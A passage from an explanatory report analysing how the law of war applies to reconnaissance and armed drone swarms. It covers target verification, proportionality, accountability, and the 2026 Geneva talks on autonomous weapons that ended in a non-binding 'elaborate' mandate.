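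The last part, which Sari calls individuation, is easy to overlook. In four minutes a crew could carry a light mortar away, and the farmer could park a trailer where it had stood. Position errors also matter, because the nine-metre one from the farmland search would be more than a third of the distance to the house.

Proportionality comes after verification, because it applies only to attacks on military objectives. A commander therefore can't make up for a weak identification by showing that few civilians are nearby. If the tube is a mortar, the commander has to weigh the likely harm to any civilians in the house against the advantage of destroying the mortar, which is much greater if it is about to shell a company of soldiers than if it has no ammunition. The treaty doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage can justify, but it does require the commander to choose a weapon that limits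 the harm. If the drone's small charge would destroy the mortar, a salvo of shells would be hard to justify.

The commander must also call off the attack if a child runs into the yard before anyone fires. That is only possible if someone is still watching, but the quadcopter that found the tube may already have flown on to search the next strip.

### What counts as feasible

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking both humanitarian and military needs into account. A commander under fire doesn't have to wait an hour for a perfect picture. But if the mortar is silent and another quadcopter could see the far side of the tube in two minutes, it is hard to argue that a second look wasn't feasible.

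A firing mortar leaves the commander less time but provides better evidence that the target is a mortar and not a drainpipe. Skipping a second look is therefore harder to justify when the tube is silent, although the commander may be more tempted to skip it then for fear of losing the target. In both cases the commander must still check who is in the house, if there is any way to do so.

Swarms also raise the legal standard, because what is feasible depends on the means an army has. A unit with 30 quadcopters overhead can easily look again, which a unit with one pair of binoculars may be unable to do. An army that gives one officer 118 marks and 20 seconds for each is partly responsible for the shortage of time. A court might still accept that this officer did everything feasible, but the people who planned the process would have more to explain.

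The law doesn't set a percentage for how certain an attacker must be. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* cites the appeal judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, in which the test was what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. In the farmland search, only 15 per cent of the marks were right after one look. A commander who knew that and fired anyway could hardly claim a reasonable belief, but one who had seen only the words "high confidence" might have a better defence. That is a good reason to show the software's accuracy record on the screen.

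### Who answers for an error

Suppose a strike kills a farmer because the commander mistook his drainpipe for a weapon. If the commander did everything feasible and the mistake was honest and reasonable, there may have been no violation, and in that case nobody is legally to blame. The army might still compensate the family, but it would be doing so voluntarily.

If the commander failed to take an obvious second look, the state is responsible for the breach, as it is for other acts of its armed forces. Convicting the commander of a war crime is much harder because it generally requires intent, though some courts have accepted recklessness. Carelessness alone is more likely to lead to discipline.

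With a swarm, more people contribute to a mistaken attack. A contractor may have mislabelled pictures of drainpipes, a tester may have used the wrong terrain, a designer may have left the age of the picture off the display, and the officer may have had only 20 seconds to decide. Each failure may be too minor to punish. The treaty's duty of precaution falls on those who plan or decide on the attack, and it is unsettled whether that includes a drone operator who only forwards a target nomination. Only the state controls the whole chain, so holding it responsible for the combined failure is more promising than searching for one guilty person. But an investigator would have to show that the process as a whole fell short of what was feasible.

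### Legal review of software that changes

Under Article 36, a state that develops or buys a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. An armed swarm clearly needs such a review. An unarmed swarm isn't a weapon, but there is a good argument that it is part of a method of warfare, because its reports help determine what the artillery hits.

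A legal reviewer has to judge the recognition software together with the way it is used. Using software that produces a list on which 85 per cent of the marks are wrong isn't unlawful if trained people check every mark and reject the false ones. It would be very hard to use the same software lawfully on armed drones that attacked every mark in an inhabited district. The review therefore has to cover the number of people checking the marks and the time they get, both of which an army can change without changing the software.

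Retraining is harder still, because a new model may replace the reviewed one within a day. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, called on states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The experts left that provision out of their final report, and France complained about the omission when it listed the report's gaps. The American delegation agreed that when to review a modified system needed more work, but said the group had run out of time. The report therefore gives no guidance on when a new review is due for an army that retrains a model in flight, as the AUKUS partners did.

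### What the experts adopted on 4 September

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, its members told a group of government experts to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements could become parts of an agreement, but the members left open whether it would be binding.

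Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, led 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, in den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' software-generated transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe the weapons, confirm that the law of war applies to them, require control and human judgement, and include measures on risk and accountability.

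On the final day, the United States and Russia forced out several safeguards, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). A longer summary by 谭 for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), lists three: that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that a person review AI-identified targets before a strike. The changes came in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone. Washington and Moscow each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

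The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen, but diplomats have publicly confirmed much of the broad outline of its report. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report, as delegates described it |
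|---|---|---|
| What the weapons do | "Identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention | Kept, with more stress on what a system is capable of |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement required; Italy said people may exercise them directly or indirectly |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
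| System changes its own mission limits | No significant change without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
| Modified weapons | Review if targeting functions change significantly | Missing, according to France |

The loss of the human review of targets most affects what a person still decides. The objection to requiring this review is understandable, because these weapons are defined by their ability to attack without a person's intervention, and a duty to review every target would come close to banning that use. A ship defending itself against a dozen missiles couldn't comply. A rule limited to attacks on land targets near civilians would have avoided that problem, but the published accounts don't mention anyone proposing it.

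The December draft also asked states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. People set the first three limits when they draw a box for a drone. The fourth, a cap on the number of attacks, limits the harm even when the recognition software is wrong every time.

### What it means to select a target

Nearly every definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the word "select", but Sari points out that there is no authoritative account of what selecting involves. In NATO's targeting process, staff select targets in stages, applying one test after another to many candidates until a few remain and someone approves them for attack.

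On this account, people and software share the selection even in an autonomous weapon. A commander who orders a swarm to attack enemy mortars has already chosen the type of target, and the software then finds a particular mortar. If "selecting" covers both steps, the machine never selects alone, but if it covers only the second, the definition leaves out the commander's part. Sari would therefore focus less on the verbs and more on who does which part of the work.

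In the farmland search, that would show how much the software does even when an officer is legally the one who selects the target, because the software discards 9,882 of the 10,000 objects before the officer sees any.

Sari's other main conclusion is that the duty to verify a target continues after launch when the weapon is to find the target by itself. A person who picks a particular mortar and then launches a weapon at it can finish verifying the target before the launch. If the weapon is to search for mortars, the person can decide in advance that enemy mortars are lawful targets, but the duty applies to the actual object, and nobody can verify a mortar that hasn't been found yet. This also affects proportionality, since a commander can't weigh the danger to a farmhouse without knowing that there will be a target beside it.

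The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, disagrees. According to Sari, it suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launch, and holds that nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. By Sari's argument, an operator cannot meet the first demand when using a weapon that looks for its own targets. Opponents of such weapons could conclude that a person must always look again before the strike. Supporters could reply that the person keeps the duty but may rely on the machine for the facts, as gunners have long relied on radar. Which side is right depends largely on how reliable the machine is at the task, and a camera looking for mortars near barns is much less reliable than a radar tracking missiles at sea.

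### A swarm and a separate gun

In most of the systems covered so far, a drone finds the target and something else fires at it. The June 2026 draft, as Sari quotes it, covered "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components". The word "combination" means the camera and the gun needn't be on the same vehicle.

In den Bosch put on record how the group understood the description during the last afternoon, before the final closed session. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the test is what a system "is capable of", not its purpose or primary function. An attack on a "specific group of targets" doesn't count as autonomous if the people planning it have determined the group themselves, such as a formation they have identified. Choosing a type of target and letting the system find examples doesn't meet that condition.

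| Arrangement | Inside the description? |
|---|---|
| The swarm reports, an officer chooses and a howitzer fires | No, because a person intervenes |
| The swarm sends positions straight to a howitzer, which fires | Yes, because the parts work together as one system |
| The same, with an approval step that someone can switch off | Probably, because the system is capable of attacking without approval |
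| An armed swarm attacks a formation that an officer has identified | Probably not |
| An armed swarm attacks any mortar it finds in a zone | Yes |

These answers are interpretations of the chair's explanation, and states may dispute them. For a swarm connected directly to a gun, the Geneva description is less open to argument than the American directive. It is also stricter about a switch, because the designers' intentions don't matter under it.

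A test of capability is hard to apply to software that currently requires approval but may need only a small update to act without it. The chair's explanation doesn't settle whether a system is "capable" of something it could do after an update. Outsiders would also have trouble checking, since they can rarely inspect the software.

The most common arrangement, in the first row of the table, falls outside the description of an autonomous weapon however briefly the officer looks. The December draft asked states to prevent automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. The officer with 118 nominations to approve is probably at greater risk of it than anyone who supervises such a weapon, yet the Geneva text contains no safeguard for that officer. The general duty to verify still applies, but without a minimum time, a required picture or a test of the software.

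### What states want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty with two firm limits on autonomous weapons. In a summary of its proposals (ICRC, 2026), it calls for a ban on those designed or used to target people directly. The rest could attack only military objectives "by nature", meaning things that are always military, such as tanks. The ICRC also wanted to keep the paragraph that describes the weapons intact, calling it "essential" in its working paper (ICRC, 2026).

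Under the proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack the mortar in the farmyard but not the farmhouse, even if enemy soldiers had turned the house into a command post. It couldn't target the crew, though a strike on the mortar might kill them. The proposal fits the evidence that software is much better at recognising vehicles than at judging a person's status. The limits would be a real burden on armies, because even one as short of soldiers as Ukraine's would have to keep a person choosing every human target. They also wouldn't eliminate false alarms, since the software could still mistake a drainpipe for a mortar.

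Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting treaty negotiations. They wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria argued that more discussion wouldn't settle what the experts had left open, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Even close allies such as the AUKUS partners face that problem when they share targets.

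Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that it doesn't change the law. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement neither create new legal standards nor require constant direct control at every phase. Turkey reads "must" in the text as a reminder of duties each state already has. It also insisted that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data.

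Turkey is right that the report isn't binding, and Panama, which wants a treaty, said the same. But Turkey's statement doesn't release it from customary law. If the duty to verify is customary, as Sari says, Turkish officers have that duty anyway. Turkey was careful to say only that accepting the text didn't mean recognising the "must" provisions as settled custom.

Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It argued that such weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war, and repeated that each state should choose its own form of human control. More accurate weapons could spare civilians, and a ban might prevent that. But this benefit depends on low error rates, and Russia hasn't published any error rates.

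The US delegation praised the September report but objected partly on the grounds that states needed to work out in more detail how existing law applies to these weapons. It suggested a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The argument is reasonable for the missing provisions on retrained models, which are difficult to write, but it explains less well why delegates removed provisions the group had worked on for years. The Post noted that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several similar safeguards. The United States may object less to the safeguards than to being bound by them, especially while the Pentagon is revising the directive.

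India took a position between the camps, supporting the agreed elements but wanting more time for discussion and warning against stigmatising a new technology. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

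The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block an agreement. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

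*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night of the talks. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account mostly records how the wording changed. A proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen still contained a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and both were gone by half past three.

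The remaining decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", in the words Løvold quotes, and the expert group is to report back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument. Around 100 countries had backed the move towards regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

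"Elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty, since the UN General Assembly used the same verb in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote a convention on cybercrime. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal, whereas the Geneva decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Comparison with the seven states' proposal supports the campaigners' view, since the new mandate has a later date and no commitment to a treaty.

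Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside this convention. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did so after consensus there had produced only partial limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left it, but it still led most countries to give up the weapon. India, South Africa and Russia warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and a treaty without the main developers of autonomous weapons would have less direct effect on how armies use them.

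In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, so a separate negotiation would probably have enough participants. If its drafters used the September description without widening it, the treaty would cover a swarm that fires by itself but not one whose target nominations an officer approves after 20 seconds.
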